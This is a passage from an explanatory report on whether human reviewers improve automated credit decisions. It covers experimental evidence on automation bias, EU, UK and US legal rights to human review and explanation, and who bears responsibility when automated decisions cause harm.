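| The model alone, with no person | 0.823 |

The model's predictions improved people's decisions, but people's input did not improve on the model's predictions. Participants could not judge their own accuracy or the model's. Confident participants were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and in two versions of the loan task they were less accurate. With one exception, participants also did not rely more on the model when its predictions were better. Reviewers need to distinguish good predictions from bad ones to achieve both a high catch rate and a low wrongful override rate.

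The participants were not loan officers, and they saw the same seven facts that the model used, so they had no information to add. By contrast, suppliers with private knowledge of their customers improved on a model in the trial by Costello and colleagues.

Advice can also change what people are trying to achieve. In a later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked some members of the public to decide on government loans for home improvements and others to decide on bail. A government lender wants to be repaid but also wants to help people on low incomes. The risk score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also made them more cautious. They refused more applicants at the same level of risk, as they judged it themselves, which reduced government aid by 8.3%.

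An official who used to lend at a 10% risk of default might thus start refusing loans at that risk once she sees the figure on her screen. Neither the catch rate nor the wrongful override rate would show this change unless someone had first written down how much risk the programme was meant to accept.

### Bankers and a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). It first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. In the lending version, each received a small sum that tripled in value and then chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict who would pay back the most. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic"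 one used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans.

The researchers then asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Each banker's pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. About a third of participants had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. They knew which AI they had, and the researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

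The warning did not help. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without an AI, they had tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italians.

Yet participants followed neither model closely. When an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. They gave up most of the benefit of the AI's predictions but still took on some of its bias. The task was a game with small sums, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a bank. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for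 clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015 for people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than they do. In their experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

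Automation bias lowers the catch rate, and algorithm aversion raises the wrongful override rate. The same reviewer can show both, for example by trusting the software for months and then overruling it for weeks after it makes one bad mistake. Training staff to be more suspicious may help them catch more errors but still leave the bank worse off, because they may also overrule more correct decisions.

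### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' own estimates from tissue samples with the estimates they gave after seeing an AI's. In this experiment, each 10-point difference in the AI's estimate moved the expert's final answer by about 4.4 points. Some movement is sensible if the AI is good, but an expert who moves towards every suggestion also moves towards the wrong ones.

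Seeing an AI's answer also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake declined to judge about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. This matters for a bank because "I can't tell from this file" is often the right response to a doubtful application, and should lead somebody to ask for more documents.

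Workload makes anchoring worse. The pathology experts seemed to give the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that a language model had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, said that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts also have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

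Errors are also rare. A loan officer who reviews forty files an hour meets a mistake about every 50 minutes if the software is wrong on 3% of them. If better software reduces the rate to 0.3%, she meets about one a day and agrees with the software the rest of the time. Reviewers miss many errors even when errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

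The reviewer often lacks independent information. If the software has counted an insurance payout as regular income, a screen that shows only "annual income: £62,000" gives her no reason to object. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch AI errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that somebody must supervise an agent while it works.

People can still miss an agent's mistakes when they are shown its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking such records. With a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not noticeably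 more accurate. A firm that judged the display by surveying its reviewers could therefore overestimate how much it improved their accuracy.

Finally, a loan officer who overrides a refusal can be blamed if the borrower defaults, but nobody finds out if she accepts a mistaken refusal. A bank that punishes only visible mistakes therefore encourages her to accept the software's refusals. Participants in most experiments face no such pressure, so the experiments may understate how readily bank staff go along with the software. But incentives can also improve review. When participants in the "I don't know" experiments were paid for correct answers, they overrode the AI more often and became more accurate.

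### Does a reviewer give false comfort?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from this kind of evidence that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because the promise of a human check reduces objections. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

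He proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the vague environmental claims that critics call greenwashing. They advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has measured it.

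Although banks are not government agencies and the public does not vote on their credit models, a bank could easily adopt the part of Green's proposal that requires evidence that a reviewer catches mistakes before relying on one. The Post Office's subpostmasters signed accounts they could not check, which is a good example of the harm Green has in mind.

Defenders of human review reply that the experiments mostly tested bad review, and that anyone, even an auditor, would fail with 15 seconds, no independent facts and no training. Faas and colleagues draw on four requirements for effective oversight: the overseer must be able to change the result, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to work, and want to do the job properly. A loan officer who reviews forty files an hour meets at most the first. The defenders' reply is reasonable and largely compatible with Green's position,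 since Green also wants institutions to show that their form of oversight works. The open question is whether anyone has a form of oversight that works.

### What researchers have tested

The best direct evidence is for having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's answer. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, this produced the highest score of any arrangement involving a person, 0.813, and halved the remaining gap to the model. Part of the gain came from practice, since seeing the model's answers to earlier cases taught people to make better first guesses. In the parallel experiment on bail, this order also greatly reduced the racial difference in how much a high risk score raised people's estimates. But participants still did slightly worse than the model alone. Reviewers who form their own view of every case also do all the work the software was supposed to save, so a bank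 would probably use the method for large loans or a random sample.

There is only indirect evidence for guaranteeing reviewers enough time per case. The pathology experiment suggests that haste increases reliance on the AI, and tired officers at the Chinese lender made worse changes to the software's recommendations. Neither study tested a minimum review time, and extra time would not help a reviewer who has no further information to examine.

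Planted errors are fake mistakes that a firm slips into the reviewer's queue. *EduPanel* shows that they work as a measuring tool, but it does not test whether they also keep reviewers alert. Staff who expect fakes might check more carefully, or they might learn to recognize the fakes.

Tracking overrides means recording each one, with the reason for it, and later comparing it with what happened. The Chinese lender did something similar when it began judging officers by the defaults on their past loans, with mixed results. How a firm tells reviewers about outcomes also matters. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned the true outcome after every case did worse than those who were told no outcomes. After the first result, they began to give extreme estimates, as if a borrower who repaid had never been a risk. A monthly summary of a reviewer's last few hundred overrides may well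 avoid this, although the experiment did not test one.

Explanations of the software's reasoning have produced inconsistent results. They made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. The researchers caution that such patterns do not prove cause and effect, but the finding fits the evidence from lending. An officer who finds out when the council will finish digging up the baker's street adds a fact to the file, but she adds very little if she only reads the finished recommendation and agrees or disagrees.

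### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose a bank puts 50 files with a known error and 500 files known to be correct into a reviewer's queue. She corrects 20 of the 50 and wrongly changes 10 of the 500, which gives the 40% and 2% from the first example. But 10 files are so few that her true wrongful override rate could easily be anywhere between about 1% and 3.5%. At a catch rate of 40% and 300 errors in 10,000 decisions, review breaks even at a wrongful override rate of 1.2%, so the bank still cannot tell whether she helps. Narrowing the range to between 1.6% and 2.4% would take about 5,000 correct files. To review that many, a bank will usually have to combine the results of a whole team.

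Tests with planted errors only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. The planted errors also have to be clearly wrong. A borrower's default does not show that approving the loan was a mistake, since about one in twenty loans with a 5% risk of default will default even if the lender judged the risk correctly. A payout that the software counted as income is a better test, because anyone with the bank statement can confirm the error.

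Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that to prove a machine biased a reviewer, one must know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. If a bank and its software supplier understand fairness differently, they will disagree about which decisions were errors. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

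A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by sending a random half of its cases to a reviewer, letting the software decide the other half, and comparing the results. This measures the net effect of review without anyone labelling each decision right or wrong. The method works well for late payments, fraud losses and successful complaints, but less well for refused loans, because nobody sees whether the applicant would have repaid. A bank should not use it on decisions where the law or decency requires human review.

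### Regulators' own doubts

Some officials share the researchers' scepticism. Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think human checks on individual outputs are an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make somebody responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using AI.

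Researchers at the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) similarly wrote that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This finding is uncomfortable for the Commission, which proposed the EU's AI Act, because the Act relies on human oversight to protect people's fundamental rights.

None of these officials is arguing for less human control. In its final guidance, the Financial Stability Board asks for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, and a bank could quote that to support adding another approver. The executives' remarks suggest spending the money on testing the system and checking the results instead. Their approach also has a weakness, because an executive responsible for 10,000 decisions knows even less about each file than the reviewer did. But the executive, unlike the reviewer, can order a trial to find out whether the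 review helps.

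## When does the law require a person to take part?

A bank can run a trial to find out whether its reviewers make decisions more accurate, but it must keep any reviewer the law requires, whatever the result. In lending, the law seldom requires a reviewer before the decision. The European Union and the United Kingdom mostly give refused applicants the right to reach a person afterwards. US federal law gives refused applicants the right to know the reasons, but not to discuss them with a person.

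Suppose the baker trades in her own name. Her bank's software refuses the loan without anyone looking at it, because her 7% risk of default is above the 6% limit.

### The European ban and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of information about people. Article 22 gives everyone the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Closing someone's account would probably also qualify, but blocking a £12 card payment is unlikely to.

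In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), read the article as a prohibition. A lender can therefore break it even if no applicant complains, although the wording suggests that the applicant has to object.

The ban has three exceptions. A company may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

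These exceptions leave room for a great deal of automated lending. Most of the argument is about the word "necessary". A bank that gets 50,000 card applications a day can argue that it needs software to answer them promptly. This is harder to argue for a bank that gets 30 business applications a week, because an officer could read them all. Consent is also doubtful when applicants must accept an automated decision or get no loan, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given.

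The European Commission's 2025 proposal would settle the argument about necessity in the lenders' favour by letting a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that this would move away from the general ban. The digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists changes on cookies, research and biometric checks in that position, but none on automated decisions. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer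 Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so Article 22 remains unchanged.

### How much involvement is enough

Because Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated, a lender could try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers the relevant data.

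A loan officer who gets forty files an hour and sees only the word "decline" would probably fail this test, while one who spends half an hour talking to the applicant would pass. Most banks' arrangements fall between these two, and the guidelines set no minimum time per case.

A regulator might look at how often the officers disagree with the software. This is useful evidence if they never do, but careful officers will also rarely disagree with good software.

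A bank can weaken an applicant's position under Article 22 by adding a human reviewer, because the article's safeguards cover only fully automated decisions. If software alone refused the baker, she can demand that a person get involved. She loses that right under Article 22 if a hurried officer followed the software's advice and had just enough influence that the decision no longer counts as fully automated, even though the officer may have added nothing.

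The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit narrows this gap. If a lender uses any automated processing to assess a consumer, she can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review. National laws must apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The directive covers people who borrow for private purposes, so it would help the baker with a loan for a new kitchen at home but not for an oven in her shop.

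### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay and passes them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

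If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of her score. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision where it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's application in almost all cases where the score was low.

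Under the ruling, if a bank's loan officer signs every refusal but nearly always follows the agency's score, the agency has already made the automated decision. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so it may depend on a national law that authorises scoring. The German court had serious doubts about whether Germany's law was good enough.

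The test also depends on what lenders do with a score, which the agency cannot fully control. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another asks such applicants for more documents and lends to 40 of every 100. The same score looks like a decision at the first bank but only one piece of evidence at the second. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 would have to know how lenders use its scores and persuade the first bank to change.

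### What an explanation has to contain

The facts of the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) show how poor an explanation of an automated decision can be. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as unable to afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

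An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should get the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

The CJEU held on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation's main purpose is to let them use their right to contest the decision. The court therefore found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to argue their case.

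The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions a more helpful form of explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. The baker's bank might write that her sales had halved over four months, and that if they had stayed level, her estimated risk would have been 5% instead of 7% and it would have lent to her. She would know at once that she had lost the loan because of the roadworks, and could send the bank the council's notice. She could not learn this from the bank's formula unless she was able to work through it herself.

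A lender can still choose which difference to mention. Perhaps a smaller loan or two more years of trading would also have brought her under 6%. Telling her to trade for two more years would be accurate but wouldn't help her this winter.

Agencies often respond to such requests by citing trade secrets. According to the CJEU, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Austria had a rule that generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret, but the GDPR does not allow such a rule. An expert at the authority can check a formula in a way that CK could not, so this may be better for her than receiving the formula.

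### Credit scoring under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR regulates the decisions lenders make, and the EU's AI Act regulates the systems they use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness and giving them credit scores. Adding a loan officer to the process does not change a system's high-risk status, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

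The same entry exempts AI that detects financial fraud. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the 2026 amendments did not change the substance of Annex III, so the exemption remains. The exemption suits blocked card payments better than account closures after a fraud alert. The GDPR still applies to those closures, but the AI Act's extra duties for credit scoring do not.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also tell applicants that it is using such a system on them.

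Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. The Act does require approval of single results in one other area, remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features. When AI is used for this, at least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank could meet Articles 14 and 26 with a trained team that watches refusal rates, samples cases and can switch the model off. The evidence on review suggests that this on-the-loop control may protect applicants better than an officer who approves every file.

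Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to credit scoring. The amendments kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but changed the dates of particular provisions (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Leaseurope, the leasing and car rental federation, gives its members the same date.

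The delay may last much longer for models that are already in use. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system that was on the market before that date only once somebody significantly changes its design. According to the preamble, a single copy on the market is enough to exempt later copies of the same model, so a supplier that sells one copy of a scoring model in November 2027 can still sell the unchanged model in 2029. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged, but banks' systems have no such deadline.

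Lenders regularly refit their models with recent data, so a lot will depend on whether a refit counts as a significant change in design. Meanwhile, suppliers have a reason to launch before the deadline, and banks have a reason to keep an old model even if a newer one would wrongly refuse fewer people.

### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers an applicant refused by an officer who read a score, whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. It applies to decisions that a bank takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person is involved. RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the wording, which requires the bank to give her "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. She has this right only if she considers that the decision harms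 her health, safety or fundamental rights, and it does not entitle her to a new decision.

The last paragraph of *Article 86, EU AI Act* grants the right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR's explanation comes first when a refusal is fully automated. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which had campaigned for the article, replies in effect that people cannot challenge a decision they do not understand. Both can be right, because the article adds little for the baker whom software refused but a good deal for her neighbour, whose officer copied the software's answer.

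It is less clear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. Before the amendments passed, Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX, and the postponement covers only parts of Chapter III. But those parts include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit model is high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can therefore demand an explanation of one yet. An applicant could answer that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III. Until a court decides, a bank that can already explain its decisions loses little by doing so.

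### The UK's switch from a ban to safeguards

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

The general ban no longer applies, so a lender may let software make significant decisions if it has any ordinary legal ground for using the personal data. It doesn't have to show that automation is necessary or ask for explicit consent. A similar restriction to the old one still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. If the baker's bank used her record of medical payments to predict default, it would need her explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

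In return, the lender must provide safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone. It must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The baker would have much the same rights in the EU under the contract exception, but a British lender no longer has to justify automating the decision.

The Act also addresses token review by treating a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. These could make the test clearer, for example by setting out what a reviewer must be able to see, but they could also lower the standard without a new Act.

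British courts may take the two CJEU rulings into account but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU. A credit agency in London therefore cannot be sure whether its score counts as a decision.

### American lenders owe reasons, not a person

No general federal law in the United States gives a borrower the right to a human decision-maker. Lenders can fully automate consumer credit decisions, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to give a reason when they deny credit.

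A lender that rejects a consumer's credit application must give her an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. If the refusal relied on a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to know which agency supplied it, to get a free copy and to dispute mistakes in it.

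These duties apply whether a person or a program refused the loan, so an American lender cannot reduce them by adding a reviewer. They also cover business borrowers, though firms with revenue above $1 million usually have to ask for the reasons.

A lender using a scoring model has to calculate which reasons are the "principal" ones, and the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Here are invented points for the baker under a system with a pass mark of 175.

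| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent sales | 10 | 45 | 48 |
| Debts compared with income | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Years of trading | 40 | 38 | 44 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 130 | 177 | 224 |

The first method shows her biggest shortfall in recent sales, at 35 points against 12 for debts. The second puts debts first, at 42 points against 38 for recent sales. Both results are valid, but they would lead her to respond differently. If the notice named only her debts, she would not learn from it that she should mention the roadworks. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so the notice could include both of these.

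Complex models make the calculation harder, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a circular that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by claiming that its model is too complicated to explain. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change.

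The bureau's larger change to Regulation B, which it proposed in November 2025, would remove liability under the regulation for neutral rules that put one group at a disadvantage without intent to discriminate. Applicants would still get their reasons, but those reasons would be less useful for challenging a model with unequal results.

### One refused loan under three laws

The table assumes that software alone refused the baker, that she trades in her own name and that the bank used no sensitive data.

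| | EU | UK | US (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person decide? | Yes, unless the contract, consent or legal authorisation exception applies | No | No |
| Must the bank give reasons? | Yes, an explanation she can understand, on request | It must give information about the decision, and explain the logic on request | Yes, the specific principal reasons, or notice that she can ask for them |
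| Can she demand a review by a person? | Yes, where an exception allowed the automated decision | Yes | No, though she can dispute errors in her credit report |

If the baker turns her bakery into a limited company, the European columns change much more than the American one. The GDPR and its British version protect living individuals, and the AI Act's entry on credit scoring covers only "natural persons", so the company has none of these rights. The baker might keep some of them if the bank scored her personally as the loan's guarantor. The American company would still be entitled to reasons. European law gives an incorporated firm no right to a conversation with a loan officer, although these conversations seem to improve lending decisions most for small firms.

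### Are these rights more than a formality?

Critics say that hardly anyone uses such rights and that a bank can give those who do a token reviewer. A rough calculation illustrates the first complaint. If a lender wrongly refuses 500 people a year, 4% of them ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the mistakes she sees, then eight people get their refusals corrected and the other 492 have to find another lender or go without a loan.

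Going to court is also slow, and few people would do it over a credit card. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, and was still trying to enforce the judgment more than five years later.

But a single case can affect other people. CJEU rulings bind courts across the EU, so OQ's complaint changed the legal position of every credit agency there. Similarly, if a bank's reviewer finds that the software failed to count maternity pay as income for one of the eight successful applicants, the bank can correct the rule for everyone, provided the reviewer reports the cause instead of just approving the loan. Some duties apply even if the applicant does nothing. American lenders have to send their notices to everyone they refuse, and a European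 authority can enforce Article 22 without a complaint.

The complaint about token reviewers is harder to answer because the European guidelines, the British definition and Article 26 all describe a suitable reviewer by authority, competence or influence, but none requires a bank to show that its reviewers find mistakes. Green wants that kind of evidence from government agencies. A reviewer who reads the same screen as the software's first user and confirms the refusal in a minute may well meet the law's literal requirements.

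An explanation makes this kind of review harder to get away with. If the baker knows that four months of low sales caused the refusal, she can send proof of the roadworks, and the reviewer has a new fact to accept or reject. Without an explanation, she can only ask the bank to look again at what it already has. The right to an explanation is therefore probably the most valuable one in the table, though in the United States she has no right to have her reply read.

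Authorities could easily check how human review works in practice by asking each lender how many people requested a review, how long reviewers spent on each case and how many decisions they changed. A lender that upheld all of 3,000 contested refusals, for example, would need to explain why.

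## Who answers when an automated decision does harm?

A lender that upholds all 3,000 loan refusals that applicants contested may have nobody who can explain why. The loan officers may truthfully say that they followed the score, the analysts that they built the model but did not choose the cut-off, and the supplier that it never lent anyone money.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a general form of this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine if they could predict and control its behaviour. A firm that builds a lift with a weak cable meets both conditions. A learning machine, however, changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a new case. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for them in the traditional sense, and that society must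 either stop using them or accept the gap.

One reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. A bank that lets a learning program set credit limits knows the program may do something odd, so it is fair to make the bank pay when that happens. This settles who compensates the customer but not who is to blame, because the person who approved the program may have been careful but unlucky.

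In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest employee takes blame that belongs elsewhere, and the system keeps its reputation. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner. The Post Office's subpostmasters fit her description well, and so would a loan officer reviewing forty files an hour.

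A bank can have both problems at once if it blames the officer for one bad refusal and holds nobody responsible for the cut-off that caused thousands of them.

### A price nobody expected to use

Courts have to attribute a program's actions to somebody. Singapore's Court of Appeal showed one way of doing this in *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded with a program that set its own prices. The programmer had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when it had too little market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

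On 19 April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut off the data that fed its exchange, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange's software then classed two customers as having too little collateral and automatically bought ether on their behalf. Almost the only offers left were from another customer, B2C2, whose program sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, then worth about $3.7 million. The normal price for that much ether would have been about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms said that completed trades were final, and B2C2 sued.

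Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which requires that one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew. But no person had known about the trades as they happened. Four of the five judges held that B2C2's program only did what its programmer had told it to do, so the court should ask what he knew and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price to exploit someone's mistake, so Quoine lost on the contract claim.

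The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method works for fixed rules because a person chose the price of 10. If a learning program had arrived at that price through trial and error, nobody's knowledge would explain it, and the court would again face Matthias's gap. A court could ask Lord Mance's question about any kind of software, but this would make trades less certain because either side could reopen a surprising one. The judges did not have to decide how the law should treat a program that develops its own rules.

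### A named manager and "reasonable steps"

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. It began with banks in 2016, after a financial crisis in which few executives had answered for their firms' failures. It later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager, and the firm sets out that manager's duties in a written statement. According to the law firm TLT, every activity and business area must have at least one senior manager with overall responsibility for it.

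A regulator can act against a manager personally if it can show that

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement,
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened, and
- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

The regime avoids much of Matthias's difficulty because nobody has to prove that the manager foresaw what the software would do. Her responsibility depends on whether she tested it, monitored it and could stop it. If she did everything reasonable and the model still harmed customers, only the firm is responsible for any breach.

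The best precedent is the case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, whom the Prudential Regulation Authority fined £81,620 in 2023. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The system came from a sister company, and Abarca had accepted its assurances that the system was ready without making sure that TSB checked those assurances well enough. The case did not involve AI, but an executive who accepts a vendor's word about a credit model is in much the same position.

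It can be hard to tell which manager is responsible. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regulators see no need for a dedicated AI role, which in many firms leaves the focus on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology. That would be odd for the baker's loan, because the operations chief keeps the scoring system running but the head of lending sets the 6% limit. According to Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*, the wider difficulty is that a firm's technology, operations, risk and compliance departments each tend to hold part of the knowledge about an AI system and part of the responsibility for it.

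According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), firms have also complained that it is too harsh to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding. This seems right, since a manager can always decline to use a system that nobody can explain to her.

### What the FCA published in October 2026

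In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance a senior manager needs before relying on AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the accusation on the Bank's behalf and pointed to its existing rules, surveys and meetings with firms.

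The Mills Review, published in July, found the existing framework fit for purpose and did not call for a new regime. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the rules for senior managers to stay the same, with clarification for autonomous AI.

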